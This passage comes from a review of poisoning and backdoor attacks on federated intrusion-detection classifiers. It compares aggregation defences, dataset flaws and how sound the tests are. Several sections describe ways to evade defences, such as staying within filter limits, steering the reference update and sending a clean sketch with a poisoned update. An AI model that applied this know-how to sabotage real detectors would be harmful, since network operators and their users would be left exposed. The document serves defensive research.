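The second limit is negative to allow for honest sites whose unusual traffic pulls their updates away from the reference.

For the backdoor, the malicious sites took half of their hostile flows, set three features to a fixed value and relabelled the flows as normal. They chose the features least useful for detecting intrusions. In a second version, they also tripled the update, a mild form of model replacement. The last column of the table gives macro-F1 without an attack. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all 15 classes, counting rare classes as much as common ones.

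| Aggregation | Success, plain backdoor | Success, tripled backdoor | Macro-F1, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 100% | not reported | 0.706 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.4% | 5.6% | 0.690 |
| Multi-Krum | 40.1% | 0.4% | 0.690 |
| PVBRF-ID's filter | 100% | 87.2% | 0.708 |
| Filter and clipping | 99.3% | 4.8% | 0.697 |
| Filter, clipping, noise and a limit on each parameter | 15.0% | 0.2% | 0.680 |

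The trimmed mean's 5.4% is also a rough control, because far more triggered intrusions would have passed if the trigger could fool a detector without a backdoor.

Multi-Krum's 40.1% is an average of two extremes. Aljumaily and colleagues say that it failed completely in five seeds and hardly at all in the other five, but that would average 50%. Both the average and its margin of error fit four failures and six successes. An operator trains only one detector, so multi-Krum would probably either stop the backdoor or do nothing. The outcome may have depended on the malicious sites' traffic. Multi-Krum tends to accept sites with a typical mix of traffic, so a backdoor from such a site would have a better chance.

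### Why a small backdoor passes

Aljumaily and colleagues explain that the backdoor updates were small and closely aligned with the reference. The malicious sites still trained on plenty of correctly labelled traffic, which accounted for most of each update.

If an honest update has a length of 1 and the backdoor adds a change of 0.3 at right angles to it, the poisoned update has a length of √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1.04, and a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the honest update. Both values are far inside the filter's limits and would not look suspicious among sites with uneven data.

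The trimmed mean handles each parameter separately, so the rest of the update can't hide the backdoor. The eight honest sites had little reason to change the parameters that respond to the trigger, while the two attackers changed them by a large amount in the same direction. The rule dropped the three highest and three lowest values for every parameter, which was enough to remove both attackers' values. If four sites had colluded, at least one attacker's value would have remained.

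Clipping stopped the tripled backdoor but not the plain one. Aljumaily and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their measurements suggest a possible reason. In early rounds without an attack, the typical honest update was 1.22 times as long as the reference. Clipping shortens an update of that length by only about 18%, so a plain backdoor of similar length would keep most of its strength in every round.

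Tripling that update makes it 3.66 times as long as the reference, just over the filter's limit of 3.5. The filter would then reject many of the tripled updates, and clipping would shrink the rest to ordinary size, so the attackers would contribute less often and gain no extra influence from tripling. Without clipping, the tripled updates that passed the filter kept their full size, and the attack succeeded 87.2% of the time.

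Adding noise after clipping didn't help against the plain backdoor, which still succeeded 99.2% of the time. The success rate fell to 41.1% only when the aggregator also limited how far the combined update could change each parameter. Doubling the noise lowered the rate to the 15.0% in the table. Doubling it again lowered the rate to 9.1%, but macro-F1 then dropped to 0.615.

The filter did much better against cruder attacks. When the malicious sites reversed their updates and multiplied them by four, macro-F1 was 0.091 with FedAvg, 0.650 with the trimmed mean, 0.686 with multi-Krum and 0.696 with the filter. The filter rejected 87% of their updates when they relabelled all their intrusions as normal, and 90% when they shifted every label to the next class. Even under FedAvg, these label attacks lowered macro-F1 by only 0.017 and 0.033, though an average over 15 classes doesn't measure how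 many intrusions passed as benign.

### Honest sites that look suspicious

Tightening the filter penalises honest sites, especially those with atypical traffic. When Aljumaily and colleagues lowered the length limit from 3.5 to 1.5 times the reference, the filter rejected 43.5% of honest updates. It accepted 82.4% of updates from the sites with the most typical traffic but only 33.7% from those with the least typical. Multi-Krum had a similar bias, accepting 93.5% from the most typical sites and 40.7% from the least typical. At the 3.5 limit, the filter accepted over 99% of honest updates from both groups, but also nearly every backdoor.

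Sites that send unusual updates are often the ones that have recorded rare intrusions, and learning from those intrusions is much of the reason for training together. One site training alone recognised 38% of password attacks, while the jointly trained detector recognised 61%. If the aggregator keeps discarding updates from the sites that have recorded a type of intrusion, the detector may miss it even if no one has poisoned the training.

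Thein, Shiraishi and Morii (2024), in *Personalized federated learning-based intrusion detection system*, found an extreme case of this. They used N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from nine devices infected with the Mirai and BASHLITE botnets. They split it among 20 clients, six of them malicious, and compared several aggregation rules with their own method, pFL-IDS.

The first column of results below comes from a test where every client had equal amounts of benign and hostile traffic, and the attackers labelled their intrusions as benign. For the other two columns, half of the clients had no hostile traffic. The last column is derived from the accuracy and F1 scores that Thein and colleagues report.

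| Aggregation | Missed under attack, even data | Missed under attack, uneven data | Missed without attack, uneven data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 13.9% | 50.5% | about 3% |
| Median | 31.2% | 100% | about 54% |
| Trimmed mean | 6.0% | 100% | about 46% |
| Multi-Krum | 1.1% | 76.9% | about 47% |
| pFL-IDS | 1.0% | 1.0% | about 1% |

On uneven data, the three standard rules missed about half of the intrusions even without an attack, and under attack they did worse than plain averaging (FedAvg). FedAvg had an advantage because it weights clients by how many records they have. The clients with hostile traffic had twice as many records as the others, so they got two-thirds of the weight, whereas the median counts every client equally. Multi-Krum also had a slight handicap because the researchers set it to expect five attackers when there were six.

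pFL-IDS changes both the training and the aggregation. Each client trains a shared set of layers with two final classifiers, one of which corrects for how common each class is in that client's data. This is meant to keep honest models similar even when their traffic differs. The aggregator then compares the last layers of the clients' models in two steps:

1. It averages all the models and looks for clients whose changes point away from that average, on the assumption that a successful attack pulls the average towards the attackers. It treats these clients as probably honest.
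2. It takes the median of the probably honest models as a new reference, compares every client with it, and gives each client a weight of 0 or 1.

Thein and colleagues report that this defense withstood all five of their attacks when 30% of clients were malicious, but failed against one of them at 40%. The attacks used label flipping and crude parameter changes, without triggers. The defense's first step also depends on attackers strongly affecting the average, which a small backdoor might not do.

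### Testing each client's model

An aggregator with its own labelled traffic can test the clients' models instead of comparing their parameters. The defence in *WeiDetect* calculates an F1 score for each model and fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible statistical curve, to the scores. It then keeps a fixed number of models with the highest positions on the curve. Because a higher score always means a higher position, the aggregator would keep the same models if it picked the highest scores without fitting a curve.

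In the tests, three of 20 clients were malicious. In one test, they slightly altered the features of one traffic class to confuse the model. Recall on that class fell from 76.1% to 3.6% under FedAvg, but was 74.6% with the defence. The dataset used in that test distinguishes Tor and VPN connections from other traffic and contains no intrusion classes.

A second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, does cover intrusions, and on it the defence kept recall on a relabelled class above 91%. With Krum, that recall fell to about 14% at the highest poisoning rate, while overall F1 stayed at 93.3%. FLAME matched or beat the new defence's overall F1 in some tests, but its recall on the relabelled class was lower.

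However, all eight classes in this version of the dataset were intrusions, so the results show how often the detector mistook one type of intrusion for another, not how often it classified an intrusion as benign.

Like other accuracy tests, this one should work better against attacks that make a whole class unrecognisable than against hidden triggers. The method builds its test set from records that a model already classifies correctly with more than 90% confidence, which probably leaves out many intrusions that are harder to classify.

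### When the aggregator can't see the updates

Every method so far requires access to individual updates, which reveal a good deal about a site. Aljumaily and colleagues estimated each site's mix of traffic from its updates, with a correlation of 0.81 between the estimated and true mixes. An aggregator could learn which intrusions a company has suffered, even though the company may have joined a federation to avoid disclosing them.

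Secure aggregation keeps the aggregator from inspecting individual updates by revealing only their sum. One version uses two servers. To send the value 0.02, a site sends a random number, such as 7.31, to the first server and −7.29 to the second. Neither number alone reveals the value. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the sites, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the real values.

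The sum is enough for plain averaging, but it contains no individual values to sort for a median and no separate updates to compare.

PVBRF-ID tries to filter updates while keeping them private. The two servers jointly calculate each update's length and cosine from the random-looking numbers they hold, and reveal only whether the update passed. When the traffic mix was estimated from one server's data, the estimate's correlation with the true mix fell to 0.00. It returned to 0.81 if the servers pooled their data, so the sites have to trust the servers not to do this.

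The protocol needed about 19 times as much communication as FedAvg, or 1.72 MiB a round for a model with only 2,319 parameters. These figures are estimates because Aljumaily and colleagues simulated some of the cryptography, including the comparison that decides whether an update passes. Nguyen and colleagues built a two-server version of FLAME, which took about six hours to run a round with 100 clients for a word-prediction model with some 20 million parameters.

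In *SecureDyn-FL*, Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026) combine encrypted updates with a statistical check for poisoning. They report up to 99.01% accuracy on N-BaIoT and say the check can detect adaptive attacks, but their threat model excludes sophisticated adaptive attackers and colluding clients, so it doesn't cover coordinated backdoors.

### Why the rankings disagree

The median stopped every backdoor in the FLAME tests but missed every intrusion in one of Thein and colleagues' tests. The trimmed mean was the best defence against the plain backdoor on Edge-IIoTset, but it too missed every intrusion on N-BaIoT. Both outcomes occur because these rules remove whatever only a minority of clients contribute, which may be a backdoor or knowledge of an intrusion that few sites have seen.

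Krum and multi-Krum depend more on which models resemble each other. They did well when Thein and colleagues gave all clients similar data and the attackers stood out, and badly when poisoned models were more similar to each other than honest ones were.

*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine filtering defences on images and loan records. Thirty of the 100 clients were malicious, and they poisoned a fifth of their data with parts of a shared trigger. FLAME worked in most settings, but when clients had very different mixes of classes, the attack still succeeded 91.87% of the time. The honest models then differed so much from one another that the filter could no longer separate them from the poisoned ones.

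Nguyen and colleagues found that FLAME held the attack success rate at 0% on image data, no matter how uneven they made the data. But they used different attacks from Ye and colleagues, and measured the result in a single round when the model had nearly finished training. Ye and colleagues ran FLAME throughout training, so the poisoned updates it missed could accumulate over many rounds.

Ye and colleagues also tested FLTrust, which compares updates with a reference from clean data, as PVBRF-ID does. It caught only about half of the malicious clients in most uneven settings, and the attack success rate stayed above 92%. They attribute this to differences between the aggregator's clean data and the honest clients' data. Aljumaily and colleagues took their clean flows from the same dataset as the sites' traffic, with every class represented. A real company might struggle to collect clean data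 that matches its sites' traffic so well.

### Attackers who know the rule

An attacker who knows a filter's limits can stay just inside them. Aljumaily and colleagues built an attacker that knew the filter's reference and its length and cosine limits. It sent updates at 95% of the maximum length, pointing as far towards higher error as the cosine limit allowed, and the filter rejected none of them.

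With three of ten sites attacking in this way, macro-F1 fell to 0.046 under FedAvg and 0.571 with the filter. Adding clipping to the filter raised macro-F1 to 0.641 by shrinking the updates that passed. In an earlier version of the experiment, the filter scored 0.075 higher because of a small oversight in the attacker's design, which left part of the cosine test's tolerance unused.

Without clipping, raising the cosine limit from −0.3 to 0 increased macro-F1 against this attacker from 0.571 to 0.640. But the filter then rejected 16.5% of honest updates when there was no attack, up from 0.9%.

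The choice of reference mattered even more. If the aggregator used the previous round's combined update, which every client can work out, the attackers could gradually steer it towards their own updates. The filter then accepted the attackers' updates and rejected 97% of honest ones, and macro-F1 fell to 0.017.

Multi-Krum scored 0.693 with three attackers, the best result, and the trimmed mean scored 0.597. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to their own method, because they designed the attack around its limits and not those of the other two rules. Nguyen and colleagues' test of FLAME against an untargeted attack has a similar weakness. FLAME kept accuracy at 91.31%, compared with 46.72% without a defence, but other researchers had designed the attack to defeat Krum.

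None of these studies tested a backdoor tailored to the trimmed mean. An attacker who built one could keep every parameter within the range of the honest updates, like the client that sent 0.04 instead of 0.50. The backdoor would grow more slowly, but the attacker would have many rounds to build it if the detector keeps retraining.

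## How far do the reported success rates apply to real networks?

The table lists the main tests of how often an undefended, poisoned detector accepts the attacker's chosen intrusions. Two of the rates come from papers that propose defences, *Federated Defense in the Medical Edge* (AL-Mashakbah, Alqammaz and colleagues, 2026) and *FedSecure* (Alkazaz, 2026), which measured plain averaging for comparison. The last two rows cover centrally trained detectors, so they give the share of the data that was poisoned.

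| Study | Detector | Attacker controls | Compromised share | Attack success rate | Trigger made of packets? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Anomaly | IoT devices | 20% | 100% | No trigger; recorded Mirai traffic |
| Busnel and colleagues | Classifier | Labels | Minority of a group | 53% | No trigger |
| Merzouk | Classifier | Training data | 10% | 17% to 99.99% | No |
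| Tusar and Sazid | Classifier | Data and updates | 10% | 84% | No |
| Aljumaily and colleagues | Classifier | Training data | 20% | 100% | No |
| AL-Mashakbah and colleagues | Classifier | Data and training | 30% | 91.5% | No |
| Alkazaz | Classifier | Data and updates | 30% | 91% | Not described |
| Severi and colleagues | Classifier | One machine | 1% of data | 95% | Yes, recorded connections |
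| Chathoth and Lee | Classifier | One device | 2% of data | 39% to 98% | Yes, in edited recordings |

The success rates in these rows can't be ranked against each other. Nguyen and colleagues and Aljumaily and colleagues both reached 100% with a compromised share of 20%, but their attacks differed too much for either result to predict the other. In the first study, the attacker never tampered with a client and hid unmodified Mirai traffic from a model of one weather station. In the second, the attacker rewrote the training data at two sites and marked the intrusions with three features that the detector barely used.

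The choice of trigger alone accounts for the wide range in Merzouk's row, and trigger size made a large difference in Tusar and Sazid's tests. Researchers also choose what share of clients is compromised, and they disagree about what is realistic.

### Faults in the recorded traffic

All of these rates come from recorded traffic, most of it captured in laboratories. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) reviews 89 public datasets and notes that most contain emulated traffic, which scripts and attack tools generate on a test network. It cites earlier findings that public datasets cover only a third of known attacks, and that many of the denial-of-service attacks in them don't achieve their purpose.

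In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) inspected seven widely used datasets by hand, including UNSW-NB15, ToN-IoT, Bot-IoT and the CIC collections from 2017 and 2018. They found wrong labels, features that reveal the label, attacks on closed ports and millions of near-identical flows. In the 2017 collection, every denial-of-service attack requests the same web page, so about 97% of those flows return 11,595 bytes, give or take 1%, and no benign flow has that size. A detector can score almost perfectly by learning that size, but might miss the same attack on a different page.

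Labelling errors also make the effect of poisoning harder to measure. An intrusion that the dataset's creators mislabelled as benign affects training in the same way as a flipped label, so the "clean" detector in a comparison may already be partly poisoned. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists labelling errors in both CIC collections, along with unrealistic time gaps between attacks and benign traffic.

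UNSW-NB15 is also old. It dates from 2015, before the Mirai botnet appeared, and *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) warns that it isn't specific to IoT and can't replace testing on an IoT network. Real traffic would be better, but it is hard to label. MAWIFlow, a collection of real traffic from 2011 to 2021, lacks complete labels. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) points out that automatic labelling doesn't guarantee correct labels and that more careful labelling limits a dataset's size.

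CICIoT2023 is newer and much larger, with recordings from a network of 105 IoT devices. Alkazaz used it to test FedSecure. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, checked 46.8 million valid records from the dataset and found that 54.8% exactly repeated another record. Some identical records had different labels.

By Tolay's counts, the repeated records form about 1.9 million groups with an average of 14.5 copies each, so about 59% of all records have at least one twin. Suppose a researcher randomly puts 80% of the records in the training set and 20% in the test set. If a test record has one twin, there is an 80% chance that the twin is in the training set, and extra copies raise that chance. At least 47% of the test records would therefore be exact copies of training records. (Tolay compared 39 features. Alkazaz used 46, so fewer of those records may match exactly.)

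A backdoor test may partly measure memorization if the same record appears in both the training and test sets. When the attacker adds a trigger to an intrusion in the training set and the researcher adds the same trigger to an identical intrusion in the test set, the detector has already seen that exact record labeled "benign".

Removing exact copies doesn't remove near-copies. As a partial remedy, *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) describes training on the earlier records in each capture and testing on the later ones. This is harder with ToN-IoT, because its curated file may not preserve the original order.

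### Cutting one recording into many clients

A public dataset usually comes from a single network, so researchers simulate a federation by dividing the data among clients. In *FedMADE*, Sun, Sharma and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier studies for making this division by a statistical rule. A common rule draws each client's share of every class from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller value of the parameter α makes the shares more uneven. Tusar and Sazid, AL-Mashakbah and colleagues, and Alkazaz all use this rule. It gives clients different mixes of intrusions, but all the clients' examples of a given intrusion, such as port scans, still come from the same laboratory.

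Goldschmidt and Chudá note that the same attack produces different traffic on different networks. This could make a backdoor harder to use in practice, because a trigger learned at one site would have to work on intrusions that look different at another. But it could also make poisoned updates harder to filter out, because benign updates would differ more from one another.

Sun and colleagues used CICIoT2023's list of victims to create one client for each of the 63 attacked devices. Distributed floods hit all 63 devices, brute-force attacks hit five and web attacks hit only three. The records contain no addresses, so they seem to have been unable to match each flow to the device that produced it, and to have divided each attack class among its victims instead. Their split realistically represents which devices saw which attacks, but probably not what each device's traffic looks like.

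The share of clients that an attacker controls can be misleading. Only three of the 63 clients were victims of web attacks, so an attacker who controls one of them has 1.6% of all clients but a third of those whose data can train the detector to recognize web attacks. Detection of these attacks was unreliable even without an attacker. When Sun and colleagues drew 31 clients each round, accuracy on web attacks fell to zero in some rounds. A draw of that size would leave out all three victims in about one round in eight.

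Sun and colleagues' poisoning tests don't measure this weakness. With 35% of clients compromised, FedAvg classified 94.44% of attack traffic correctly and FedMADE, their aggregation method, classified 98.20% correctly. But floods and Mirai make up almost 96% of the dataset and web attacks only 0.05%, so either detector could have missed every web attack with almost no effect on its score. Under poisoning, they compared FedMADE only with FedAvg, so the tests don't show whether it beats an existing defence.

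Some experiments are also artificial because their local datasets are very small. Merzouk's tests, for example, used 82 flows per client, and the DÏoT attack used two hours of traffic per gateway.

### Triggers that fool a clean detector

Merzouk's strongest trigger often fooled even an unpoisoned detector. Flood and colleagues found a clearer example of this in the UNSW-NB15 dataset, where protocol and TTL alone separate intrusions from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. Flood and colleagues edited the intrusions so that they appeared to use UDP and had benign TTL values. The edited intrusions evaded every model tested 100% of the time.

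Those models had no backdoor, so a "trigger" that set the same features would appear to work perfectly even if the poisoning had no effect. Tusar and Sazid, Alkazaz, and AL-Mashakbah and colleagues don't report how a clean detector handles their triggered intrusions, so the changed features alone could account for part of their success rates.

Some triggers have no clear meaning in traffic. In *PenTiDef* (2026), a defence for industrial networks, the simulated attacker averages all the values in a record and changes the label if the average exceeds a threshold. An average of unrelated quantities, such as durations and packet counts, doesn't correspond to a specific traffic pattern that an attacker could send. Honest clients may also have many records above the threshold, and the correct labels on those records would contradict the backdoor.

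*Backdoor attacks against federated learning-based IoT intrusion detection systems* (Pignati, 2025) tested two kinds of federated backdoor under constraints specific to intrusion detection. The detectors were still highly vulnerable, particularly to backdoors made with generative adversarial networks. However, the data came from CICIDS-2017 and UNSW-NB15, so the results share those datasets' weaknesses.

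### How much a few runs can show

Tusar and Sazid ran each test six times, which is more than many studies do. In one test, attacks against their defence, RepGuard, had an average success rate of 49%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about 20% to 78%, so those six runs don't show whether RepGuard is a fairly good defence or a poor one.

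Fewer runs would have given less reliable results. In a pilot with three runs on very uneven data, RepGuard's average was 36%, and it rose to 48% with six. On another dataset, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, RepGuard appeared to have a large and statistically significant advantage over an older defence after the three pilot runs, but the advantage was no longer significant after six.

Success rates also depended on the dataset. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a strong trigger succeeded at least 93% of the time against every defence in the main comparison. On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, the same defences cut its success rate from 99.9% to between 40% and 59%. Testing on only one of these datasets could therefore make such defences look either useless or moderately effective, depending on which one was used.

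Tusar and Sazid also tried to rebuild P4P, a 2026 defence whose code isn't public. On two datasets, their version classified traffic no better than plain averaging and let through at least 99% of triggered intrusions, although P4P's creators had reported improved accuracy. Tusar and Sazid attribute the failure to settings missing from the published description and don't claim the original is ineffective.

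They admit mistakes in an earlier version of their tests. For example, they rescaled the features using the whole dataset, which let information about the test records into training. Alkazaz seems to have made the same mistake, since the description puts rescaling before the split into training and test data.

### TW-Fed's untested weakness

AL-Mashakbah and colleagues designed their defence, TW-Fed, for hospital gateways whose individual updates are meant to stay secret. Each client hides its update with a random mask, and the masks cancel out when the updates are added together. The client also sends an unmasked "sketch", which condenses the update's 119,812 parameters into 1,024 numbers. The aggregator compares each sketch with the median sketch and gives the client a trust score. In the next round, the client multiplies its update by that score before masking it.

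With 30% of clients malicious, the backdoor succeeded 91.5% of the time under FedAvg, 21.3% under Krum and 6.8% under TW-Fed. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues don't report how much these rates varied between runs. They also didn't test the median, the trimmed mean or FLAME, so it is unclear whether TW-Fed improves on the stronger alternatives.

The trust formula suggests that the attackers in this test were easy to spot. Each round, a client's score moves a tenth of the way towards

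1 / (1 + e^(−12(s − 0.1)))

where s is the cosine between its sketch and the median. The malicious clients' scores typically fell below 0.15 within 12 to 18 rounds. For a score to settle there, s has to stay below about −0.04, so the malicious updates must have pointed slightly away from the median. That is surprising, because these clients poisoned only a fifth of their data. In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests, backdoor updates pointed in much the same direction as honest ones. An attacker who kept s at 0.3 would move towards a trust score of 0.92 and lose almost no influence.

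If 30% of clients are malicious and have a trust score of 0.15, while the rest have full trust, the malicious clients still contribute about 6% of the average. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues call this remaining weight negligible, but reducing the attackers' weight may only delay a backdoor that no honest client's updates counteract.

A more serious weakness is that the aggregator can't check whether a sketch matches the masked update. An attacker who controls the client's software could send a sketch of a clean update with a poisoned update, and could ignore the trust score. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues acknowledge that the aggregator can't verify the weighting, and leave proof that sketches are genuine to future work. Their test therefore doesn't cover this attack, which is the most direct way to defeat the design.

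The trigger is also hard to reproduce in real packets. It sets flow duration and packet rate to a narrow range after rescaling, but each gateway rescales its traffic using its own median and spread. The same flow would have different rescaled values at different gateways, so an attacker would have to adjust the traffic for each victim.

One of the baselines looks doubtful too. In the label-flipping tests, the attackers only relabelled intrusions as benign. A detector that labelled every flow benign would be 80% accurate, because 80% of the test flows are benign, yet FedAvg's accuracy was 61.8% when half of the clients were malicious. Unstable training might explain this, but in that case TW-Fed's large advantage over FedAvg is partly due to that instability rather than to the label flipping.

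### FedSecure's missing comparisons

FedSecure groups similar updates, discards those outside the main group and gives more weight to updates near that group's centre. Alkazaz tested it with 100 simulated clients. When 30% of them were malicious, the backdoor's success rate was 91% under FedAvg and 12% under FedSecure.

Alkazaz doesn't describe the trigger or how much data contained it. The study also tested Krum and the trimmed mean during the backdoor attack, but reports only their F1 scores on clean traffic, which can't show whether either defence stopped the backdoor. The 12% is therefore evidence that FedSecure is better against one unspecified trigger than no defence, but not that it is better than existing defences.

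Several other results conflict. On the data used in the backdoor test, FedAvg's F1 score was 0.831 without an attack and 0.743 under the backdoor. Alkazaz states that the backdoor score matches the score without an attack, but that comparison uses a score from more uneven data. Krum reportedly scored 0.80 under attack on very uneven data, where it scored only 0.642 without an attack. Alkazaz describes the results as averages of five runs with different random seeds, but also lists a systematic evaluation with multiple seeds as future work.

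Alkazaz acknowledges that poisoned updates could form the main group as attackers approach a majority, but treats this as a problem for federations with more than 40% malicious clients. It can also happen at 40% or below, because the aggregator samples only ten clients per round. When 40 of the 100 clients are malicious, they form a majority of the ten in about 15% of rounds, or about 31 of the 200 rounds in a full run.

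Neither defence was tested against attackers who adapt to it. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues list attackers who imitate the median sketch as a possible cause of failure, and Alkazaz acknowledges that colluding or slowly escalating attackers might evade the filter. The 6.8% and 12% success rates therefore apply only to the fixed attacks tested, and a real attacker could succeed more often.

A reported success rate of zero may not hold in real networks. Ariffin, Zaki and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications*, report that no backdoor succeeded against their defence, while other defences let through more than 40%. Their defence also checks each client's software and hardware, so it assumes the attacker can't get around those checks. One of their two datasets, ISCX-VPN 2016, sorts traffic by application and contains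 no intrusions.

### Evidence from working networks

Operators have been slow to adopt machine learning for intrusion detection. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite a finding that only a fraction of network monitoring and threat detection teams relied on it in the early 2020s. Teams using federated detectors can make up only part of that fraction.

False alarms are one reason for caution. If benign flows outnumber hostile ones by 100 to 1, a detector that catches 99% of intrusions and wrongly flags 1% of benign traffic raises about 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. A defence that stops a backdoor by making the detector less accurate could therefore raise too many false alarms to be usable. Median aggregation had a 12.3% false alarm rate in the FLAME tests, which would mean about 1,230 false alarms for every 100 intrusions at the same traffic ratio.

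None of the studies in the table poisoned a detector that was protecting a live network. The original DÏoT study ran a week-long test in real homes but counted only false alarms. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues measured TW-Fed's speed on Raspberry Pi 4 computers, which resemble real gateways, but used traffic from a public dataset.

In all of these studies the researchers did the poisoning themselves, so the results can't show how often criminals attempt it. Incident reports might not show this either, because a successful backdoor raises no alarm, and an investigator who finds mislabelled intrusions may have trouble telling sabotage from a labelling error.

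### What a convincing test should report

Tusar and Sazid propose a minimum for tests of defences: a range of trigger sizes, success rates for defences that don't know the trigger, several runs with paired statistical tests, and a calculated privacy guarantee if the defence uses differential privacy. The faults in the datasets and experiments suggest a longer list:

1. **The attacker's position.** The report should state what the attacker controls and knows, the compromised share, how many clients take part in each round, and how many honest clients hold the chosen intrusion.
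2. **A clean control.** Researchers should run the same triggered intrusions through a detector trained without poisoning, and give its ordinary miss rate for that class.
3. **Separate error rates.** Readers need recall for each type of intrusion and the false alarm rate on benign traffic.
4. **The origin of each client's data.** Ideally, each client's traffic comes from a different network. At a minimum, researchers should remove duplicates that appear in both training and test data, split by time where possible, and rescale features using only the training data.
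5. **Real packets.** The triggered intrusion should pass through the detector's own feature-extraction software and still do its intended harm.
6. **A fair contest between defences.** Every defence needs its own attack success rate, including simple ones such as the trimmed mean, and should face an attacker who knows how it works.
7. **Every run.** An average can hide a defence that fails completely in some runs, as multi-Krum did. Training settings should vary too, since Lavaur and colleagues found that they can change the damage from severe to slight.

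The clean control requires only one more training run per setting, and reporting every run requires only a longer table. Traffic from many separate networks is much harder to get, because the owners' reluctance to share it is the reason for using federated learning. Researchers could instead ask the owners to run the tests at their own sites and share only the error rates.
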